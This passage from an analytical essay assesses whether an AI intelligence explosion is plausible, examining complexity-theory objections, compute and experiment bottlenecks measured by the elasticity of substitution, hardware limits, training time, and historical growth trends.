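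Growth in the second case is only linear, and Naam could fairly answer that linear growth isn't an explosion. As in Ord's model, the outcome depends on how the supply of research compares with the difficulty of finding ideas. If reaching level N takes work proportional to N², growth speeds up in percentage terms only when the rate of work rises faster than N². That could happen if a better AI were also cheaper to copy, and so available in larger numbers. If the difficulty were exponential, the supply of research would have to rise exponentially with ability, which is far harder to believe. Complexity theory has no theorem about whether AI research has that kind of difficulty.

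### Gwern's replies

Gwern disputes each of the first five steps, and his best reply is to the first. A proof that a problem is hard usually means that no method solves *every* instance quickly and exactly, but real instances have structure that good methods can exploit. For example, one planning program translated its task into SAT and found a solution to a formula with 1.46 million variables and 141 million clauses, even though exhaustive search is hopeless at 100 variables.

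An approximate answer is also often good enough. The travelling salesman problem, a textbook example of a hard problem, is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for planning deliveries.

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, but he correctly adds that approximate methods have fundamental limits too. In one version of SAT, every clause contains three different variables and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Random guessing satisfies seven eighths of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more on every formula whose clauses can all be satisfied, unless P = NP, which would mean that all problems with quickly checkable answers are also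 quick to solve. But this is also a worst-case result, because the guarantee would have to cover every such formula, including ones that nobody will ever meet in practice.

Gwern also argues that a small advantage can decide a contest. By his calculation, the chess program Komodo in 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, if there were no draws, would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The human has practically no chance, even though both players examine almost none of the possible games and the program's share is only slightly larger.

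The reply that a slight advantage is enough to win a contest works well against someone who thinks clever machines would be harmless because they are only slightly better than people. It works less well as a defence of an intelligence explosion, because the size of the gain matters when an AI designs its successor. If the gains keep shrinking, the process stalls, even if the machine can win every chess match. The replies about typical cases and approximate answers therefore matter most here, while the reply about contests is relevant to the question of power.

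A further reply to every version of the argument is that the theorems limit people as well as machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not need to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. If complexity did stop progress at some level, there would be no reason for that level to be the human one.

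### Proteins and the weather

Naam's main example was computational chemistry, including protein folding, and it has since become a test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Theorists have shown that finding the lowest-energy shape is computationally hard, even in simplified models. Anyone reasoning from complexity alone would have expected computers to make little progress on long chains.

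In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in the field's blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out, and from comparisons between related proteins in different species, rather than by searching through all the possible shapes or simulating the folding. This was possible because proteins in living things are a special set, in which evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, and because biologists can tolerate errors of a fraction of an atom's width.

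So the exponential barrier, though real for the general problem, barely affected the one biologists needed to solve. The case still gives sceptics some support, because AlphaFold 2 needed data that laboratories had taken about half a century to collect, and no amount of thinking would have replaced that data.

Chaos does limit forecasting, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, for example, halving the error in the initial measurements would extend the useful forecast by two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by only about twenty. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real situation is worse, because errors at very small scales grow much faster, so the forecast horizon stays finite however good the measurements are. A superintelligent forecaster with the same instruments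 would soon be unable to predict the weather too.

The methods that worked for proteins fail here, because an approximate starting point ruins the forecast and the difficulty arises on most days, not just in rare cases. Changing the problem sometimes helps. Gwern cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Some fighter aircraft, for example, are unstable in flight, and nobody could forecast their path for long without correction. Their computers keep them level by correcting small deviations many times a second, which requires a forecast only a fraction of a second ahead.

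AI research seems more like predicting protein structures than forecasting weather, though the comparison is loose. Researchers need only a learning algorithm better than the last, not the best possible one, and they can test a candidate instead of predicting its performance a month in advance. But testing takes time and chips, and if researchers can't tell what a training run will produce without doing it, thinking harder may help them little.

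### When an assumed barrier falls

Many of the barriers in complexity theory are unproven hypotheses. People believe them because many able researchers have tried to disprove them and failed. Several were disproved in October 2026.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and theorists adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. Then *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches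 without success.

Theorists had spent years proving statements of the form "a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for problem A", usually as evidence that B must be hard. Each of those proofs also shows how to solve A quickly if B turns out to be easy. Claude's algorithm solved one such B, a problem about finding triangles in a certain kind of network, and the old proofs extended the improvement to 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of other problems.

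The first versions broke a barrier that had looked permanent, but they were of almost no practical use. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by about 1 per cent. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures also ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

Others quickly improved on the result. By 11 October, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a computer-checked exponent of 1.962 for 3SUM. If we ignore constant factors again, that would halve the work for a list of about 80 million numbers, a size that people do encounter. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a method that takes about five pages to explain. It also extended the method to finding five, seven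 or any larger odd number of entries with a given sum, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had not been able to do.

The next result was on SAT itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the worst-case time needed to solve such problems is exponential (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Weeks earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed a general form of SAT among the problems that might need different techniques.

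An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the model's algorithm does better than trying every combination only on formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits into a computer, the algorithm just tries every combination.

These results weaken the complexity argument, which starts from the claim that problems like SAT need exponentially growing computation. That claim is now false for the standard example. But the results give little support to the view that falling barriers will speed up AI. Theory and practice had already differed in the opposite direction, when planning programs solved SAT formulas with a million variables while theorists still believed in the exponential barrier. The formal growth rate did not predict what machines could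 do in practice in either case.

Matrix multiplication is the nearest thing to a direct test, since it makes up most of the work of training and running neural networks. Big O Speedrun reports that an OpenAI result lowered its exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25 in early October. AI chips mostly use the schoolbook method, with an exponent of 3, because it suits the hardware and the methods with better exponents are faster only on impractically large matrices. An AI company would notice a method that saved 20 per cent on matrices of ordinary size, but complexity theory ignores savings of that kind by design.

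### Faster computation and greater intelligence

The physical bounds limit how much computing a machine can do, and the complexity argument concerns how much extra computing helps. Neither measures intelligence directly. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter made the distinction between computing and intelligence central to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He separates a speed explosion, in which the same kind of thinking happens ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the thinking itself gets better. Solomonoff's doublings of computer speed, taken alone, describe only a speed explosion.

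Walsh adapts an example from the writer Vernor Vinge to make a related point. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He concludes that building a better mind takes more than a faster processor, which seems right. This is a good objection to forecasts that treat growth in computing speed as growth in intelligence.

This objection is weaker against the practical claim that years of progress will happen in months. Unlike the dog, AI systems that do research at the level of good human researchers can already do the work. Ord's example of a decade of research done in a year doesn't require a new kind of mind. Some of that research would presumably go into better methods of thinking, so the first kind of explosion could lead to the second.

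Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had developed a formal measure that scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The measure has a highest possible score, which a theoretical agent called AIXI attains, but no computer can run AIXI. The maximum also follows partly from how the scale is built, much as a test marked out of 100 has a maximum, and its existence doesn't show how far below it people are.

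Hutter argues that if a speed explosion accelerated a whole simulated society and its surroundings by the same factor, only outsiders would notice. The society's members would see no change, because their clocks would speed up too. AIs doing research, however, would run faster while the chip factories, laboratories and power grids around them kept to their old pace. To a mind running a million times as fast as ours, a one-day experiment would seem to last more than 2,700 years.

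## Bottlenecks in chips, power and experiments

An AI company can multiply its AI researchers by copying software, but it can't copy chips or power stations that way, or skip the three months or so that a large training run takes. The most practical version of the physical objection is that AI researchers, however fast they think, will have to wait for the same limited equipment. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion or only slow it down depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

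### How far thinking can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a producer can swap one input for another. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a company producing the same output at the lowest cost responds by using 2 per cent more compute per unit of labour, the elasticity is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, extra labour adds no output without extra compute.

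If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, research output is 2LK/(L + K), where L is labour, human or artificial, and K is compute. If both start at 1, output is also 1. With K still at 1, ten times as much labour raises output to 20/11, or about 1.8. A thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and output stays below 2 however much labour is added. With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of L × K, which keeps rising as long as labour does.

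| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting value, assuming fixed compute and equal weights. A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such company's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, if running costs are similar to today's.

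Output here means research effort, which sets the pace of progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI research could go at most twice as fast as before, which is too small a gain to call an explosion. In the row for 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting pace, so treating an elasticity of 1 as the dividing line, as people often do, can mislead. The limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 times the starting pace.

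### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. In their model, AI does the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They define an explosion as algorithm quality growing at a rate that rises without bound. If the elasticity is above 1, this happens when returns to research are also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, it happens only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also set off an explosion, a condition they find fairly implausible.

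They used 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then worked out how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

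They did this in two ways. The simple version counts raw research compute, and the other counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. Researchers then have ten times as much to work with in the simple version, but no more than before in the experiments version, because each full-scale test needs ten times as much compute.

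The two versions give opposite results. The simple version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute. The experiments version gives −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The gap comes from how prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests they were substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages, and compute still took a growing share of spending. Since companies spent a growing share on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

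Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different subsets of the data and a different way of calculating compute prices:

| Data used | Simple version | Experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, so even the optimistic version depends on how chips are priced.

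The experiments version has a worse problem, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went on research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of possible near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. The ratio is in doubt too, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. An error of the same factor everywhere would not bias the elasticity, but a change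 in the true ratio over time would.

Both versions also use data from companies with human researchers, where headcount grew perhaps two- or threefold a year. Applying either estimate to a thousandfold jump in labour means extrapolating far beyond that data.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can find out what will work in a huge model by testing small ones. If they can, raw compute is the right thing to count; otherwise, research takes more compute with every increase in model size.

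Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve the method. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale test, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one. A constant multiplier doesn't change their conclusions. But choosing informative tests is part of research, and if AI raised the multiplier from 1,000 to 10,000, the same chips would yield ten times as many useful experiments. This seems the best reason to doubt that a bottleneck observed with human researchers would limit much better researchers as much. How far the multiplier can rise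 is unknown, since some problems may appear only in large models.

Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, think nobody yet knows how people, AI and experimental compute combine to produce progress. They propose to avoid this problem by directly measuring how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable. They also ask companies to publish their spending on experiments by field and over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to both, and leaves its role to future research.

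### The argument that hardware has hit a wall

A shortage of compute would bite harder if chips stopped improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that they nearly have. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI that can do everything people do, physical work included. On robots he argues that data from the physical world costs too much to collect. The part of his case that bears on self-improvement goes roughly as follows:

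1. A chip has to move data as well as calculate. As transistors shrink, calculation gets cheaper but moving data becomes relatively more expensive, so memory now fills almost all of the chip.
2. The performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features, such as faster memory and numbers stored in 16, then 8, then 4 bits, and these are almost used up.
3. Steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply them. Without better chips, scaling up has one or two years left.
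4. The transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to the physical optimum.
5. So a superintelligence could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not extend the frontier, and its improvements to itself would be incremental.

The point about moving data is sound, and some of the features clearly can't be repeated. For example, a designer can halve the size of a 4-bit number only twice more. But the claim that chips can no longer improve meaningfully goes much further than either point. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency over a 2022 chip, though achieving it may take many years.

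Step 3 describes the present accurately but doesn't count against a feedback loop by itself. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so today's steady progress already requires exponentially growing resources. Believers in an explosion expect AI to speed up that growth by making software more efficient. Dettmers needs step 4 to rule that out, but step 4 covers only the architecture, and an architecture can be close to optimal while the methods for training it are still poor. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that was already a transformer, about 700-fold by 2026.

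Dettmers also makes two points that weaken his own case against self-improvement. He points out that small companies such as Moonshot AI reached frontier performance without many resources, and he warns the largest companies that a software innovation could turn their hardware into a liability. If he is right, hardware limits progress less than his case requires.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, wrote a direct reply. According to a summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' rated computing power, and chips that answer users' requests often use less than 10 per cent. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so nobody could judge from them what the newest clusters would deliver.

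The utilisation figures are a good answer to the claim that progress has already hit a wall, but they leave room for only a little more growth. Going from 20 to 100 per cent would be a fivefold gain, or about eight months of progress at tenfold a year. Not all of that gain is achievable, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data, which was Dettmers's original point. Dettmers and Fu debated the matter in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers again stressed the difficulty of moving data and Fu the performance that companies leave unused.

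Davidson and Houlden's simulation already assumes fixed compute, so Dettmers's argument would undermine its results only if software were also near its limit or if research needed ever larger experiments.

### The time it takes to train a model

Even with enough chips, training a new model takes time, which adds to the generation time. Tom Davidson estimated the effect in a research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

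His median estimate is that, after full automation, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. That figure ignores training time, which also has to halve for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. A company can halve it by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. This works only if the company can still spread the shorter run across enough chips.

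The delay is much larger if automation comes suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. In a simple simulation, software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, and the pace doubles with every three doublings of efficiency. Growth reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it, or 10 months if runs have already shrunk to 30 days. The infinity is an artefact of the equations, according to the note, but the dates are still useful for comparison. Unless the assumptions are extreme, the whole process can't finish within 10 months if it starts with 100-day runs.

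Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they already have, whether by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that workarounds could keep the feedback loop going despite long training runs and costly experiments. Chan and colleagues are more cautious because there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would limit progress or how far the workarounds can go.

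### Chip plants and power stations

Building more hardware is slower still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Large power stations and transmission lines commonly take several years to build. A data centre can be built much faster if the chips already exist and the owner can arrange temporary power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in about four months, powered partly by gas turbines on the site.

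The supply of compute is still growing despite these lead times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and plants already under construction will keep adding to it. But if AI took over all AI research tomorrow, a plant ordered as a result would probably produce nothing for several years. New chip designs for existing plants would come sooner. In the meantime, compute would grow at roughly its present rate, or more slowly if power or capital ran short, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

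How much the wait for new chip plants would limit an explosion again depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, unlimited AI researchers would double the pace of research once, and after that research effort could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. At 2, the wait would barely slow research. A shortage of electricity works the same way, because it limits how many chips can run but not how much useful work software gets out of each one.

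So slow construction blocks a *hardware* explosion on a timescale of months, which is partly why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

### An older list, and which answers survive

People were arguing about these bottlenecks well before large language models existed. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) tried to answer every item on a list of possible bottlenecks from the futurist Anders Sandberg. They assumed that an AI able to understand and improve its own design already existed, and they defined an "explosion" as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level.

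Sandberg's list began with economic growth and investment. They answered that governments and companies would invest heavily in any system that came close, whatever the state of the economy. This has held up better than they could have expected. They described investment in general AI as noticeably weak, but Chan and colleagues report that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Even with that much money, chip plants take time to build.

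They argue that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment. Laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. It would be a strange coincidence, they say, if research had reached the limits on the supply of scientists and the speed of experiments at the same time.

Some such methods surely exist, but the coincidence is not strange. A company that budgets sensibly spends on researchers and compute until another dollar would help equally on either, so it will feel short of both at once. The argument also doesn't show that experiments could go a thousand times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede this by assuming that the speed of physical experiments isn't a significant factor when they write that a thousand years of new science might arrive in one year.

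Several other answers relied on faster hardware. If software proved too complex to improve, the AI could leave it alone and move to chips that ran a thousand times as fast. Even if slow data movement inside the machine or the speed of light eventually limited it, the AI would have plenty of room to speed up first, because nerve signals are so slow. This reasoning suited a brain-like AI that ran at the speed of neurons. Today's systems already run on fast electronics, so much of that speedup has been used, and improving software has become the quicker route. Light-speed delays still look unimportant over the first few orders of magnitude of speedup, but data movement inside the machine, which was expected to matter only later, is already one of the main constraints.

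They worried that the first general AI might need a supercomputer, which would make copies scarce and slow the early stages. The present situation favours an explosion more than they assumed, because the enormous cluster needed to train a leading model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. They also dismissed the idea that human-level thought requires quantum computing, and nothing since has supported that idea.

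### Which bottlenecks could stop an explosion

The time needed to train models, build chip plants and expand the power supply could delay an explosion. Any of these might stretch a process of months to a year or two, and slow construction could keep hardware out of the feedback loop for several years. None of them stops software from improving in the meantime.

The need for experiments is the only bottleneck that could prevent an intelligence explosion, and it would have to be severe. If research labor and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, the elasticity of substitution between them must be below about 0.6 to keep research from going three times as fast, and below about 0.77 to keep it from going ten times as fast. The experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate puts the elasticity near zero, which would prevent a software explosion unless AI gets much better at learning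 from small tests. If their simple version is right, compute would be only a minor obstacle. There is too little published data to choose between the two versions, so the shortage of compute is a serious reason to doubt an intelligence explosion but does not yet rule one out.

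## What the history of growth and technology shows

Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to estimate how much bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion, so many sceptics argue from four historical patterns. Technologies tend to improve quickly for a while and then level off. The richest economies have grown at roughly the same rate for two centuries. Research takes more and more effort for the same gain. Companies, scientists and whole societies have long used their own products to improve themselves without setting off runaway improvement. These observations are all broadly correct, but their implications for AI depend on what caused each pattern and whether that cause would still operate once machines did the research.

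### S-curves

A quantity follows an S-curve when it grows faster and faster, then slows and levels off near a ceiling. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses world population to warn that rapid growth can follow this pattern. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the date as a joke, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes. Population growth has since slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

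According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the largest ships of the Royal Navy grew along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s if extended. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

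So curves that seem to be heading for infinity do flatten, but even if we knew that AI progress would follow an S-curve, we wouldn't know how far it would rise first. World population is projected to peak at about seven times its 1900 level. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. At the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson and Houlden estimate for effective compute, a sevenfold rise would take ten months and a 33-million-fold rise would take seven and a half years.

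One technology can also take over when another levels off. Steamships had little speed left to gain, but bombers and then missiles kept raising the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The fastest option was a ship at 18.6 knots in 1884, a bomber at 106 knots in 1919, and a missile at about 10,000 knots in 1957, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

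People disagree about how typical this is. In the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on growth since the start of farming, one reader thought that most industries grow quickly, plateau and often decline. Another answered that semiconductors, batteries and farming have all improved fairly steadily for decades, and that people may be thinking of how technologies *spread*, which has to level off once everybody has them.

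### Two centuries of steady growth

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. At that rate, people become about 29 times richer in two hundred years, but railways, electricity and computers did not lastingly change the rate. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, points out that most economists don't expect growth to take off. In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a related critique, he adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or fell slightly.

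Roodman thinks the steadiness of growth is what needs explaining. In standard growth theory, if technology, capital and population all respond to output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away, and it stays constant only when the modeller assumes it does. The most plausible source of constant growth is a steadily growing population, which supplies more and more inventors at a steady rate. But American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and growth in output per person didn't fall with it.

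Nobody is sure what has kept growth at 1.7 per cent, so extrapolating from that figure is unreliable. But this uncertainty gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion either, because whatever kept growth steady through the arrival of computers might do the same when AI arrives.

A more basic problem is that the growth of a whole economy is a poor guide to growth in one industry. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, while the American economy has grown by a few per cent. Even if AI made three years of progress in four months, the change might barely show in that year's national accounts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* doubts that output could grow explosively, because producing thirty times as much would take resources that the world doesn't have in their present form, yet it predicts an intelligence explosion.

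### Population and growth over the very long run

Two hundred years is also a short record. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of world population that go back a million years. His simplest model has two parts:

- Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
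- Better technology feeds more people, and population grows until it has used up the gain.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the exponent-2 rule that Moravec found reaches infinity. Kremer's figures fit this rule surprisingly well until recently. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
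|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | less than 0.00073% | about 95,000 years or more |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting all five in order of size by luck is 1 in 120. That is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. When Kremer set his formula to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the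 estimated population density of the Americas.

The larger worry is the quality of the data. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls estimates of population before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. A modest error can reverse the trend. On Kremer's figures, population growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent between then and 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed.

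Garfinkel concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. One critic accepted his point about the data but not his conclusion, arguing that a model with separate jumps for farming and industry has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better, but it fits poorly after 1500, when the data are most reliable and growth kept accelerating. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

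Roodman extrapolated the acceleration by fitting a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his preferred version, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Output then becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. No one should believe that last number, because it assumes the model is right, and the model fits poorly with two centuries of steady growth per person. Roodman himself interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could shoot up or collapse.

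Even if growth has come in separate jumps, the next jump could still be explosive. Robin Hanson treated history as a series of ever faster exponential phases and, by Roodman's account, projected that the next would double output in a matter of days.

Kremer's explanation for why the acceleration stopped matters more for AI than the quality of the early data. Population growth fell below the trend because people got richer and had fewer children, not because of war or famine. More output no longer meant more inventors. If AI can do research, more output can again mean more researchers, because it can buy more chips to run them on.

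### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that research yields less and less comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and they find that it has fallen sharply in almost every area they examine. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

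Chips kept improving exponentially even as research productivity fell, because research effort grew enough to make up for it, as Bloom and colleagues point out. Falling productivity therefore doesn't prove that progress is slowing to a stop. A feedback loop depends on whether research effort can keep growing fast enough to offset the decline.

Semiconductor research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 21 times. Roughly, each doubling of effort went with five doublings of density. If effort grew at a steady rate, total effort to date doubled about as often as yearly effort, so the returns to research were also about five. A feedback loop speeds up if this number is above one. Progress in semiconductors, the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, would therefore have been explosive if the number of chip researchers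 could have risen in step with the number of transistors.

It couldn't, because the researchers were people. Transistor density also isn't the same as research ability, and new chips need new factories. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden's median is only 1.2. But the example shows that a feedback loop can accelerate even as research productivity falls. Roodman makes the same point about whole economies, and Kremer's model is another example. In that model, population growth rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, even if every invention adds a fixed amount to technology and so has a shrinking percentage effect.

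Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's transistor count means adding 3,500 transistors if it starts with 3,500, but 114 billion if it starts with 114 billion, and it would be remarkable if the same number of people could do both.

### Companies and societies that improve themselves

Good's loop may not be as new as it sounds. Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its computers to design faster chips, then uses faster computers built with those chips to help design the next ones. Intel has been improving itself this way for decades, yet its growth, like Google's, has slowed as it got bigger. Vinding concludes that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can, and he grants that economic growth has jumped before.

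François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, has made the broadest case of this kind. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argues that science progresses linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. He thinks physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. In a 2017 essay, he added that armies, investors and robot factories all use their gains to make further gains, but that bottlenecks and opposing forces always bring such feedback loops under control.

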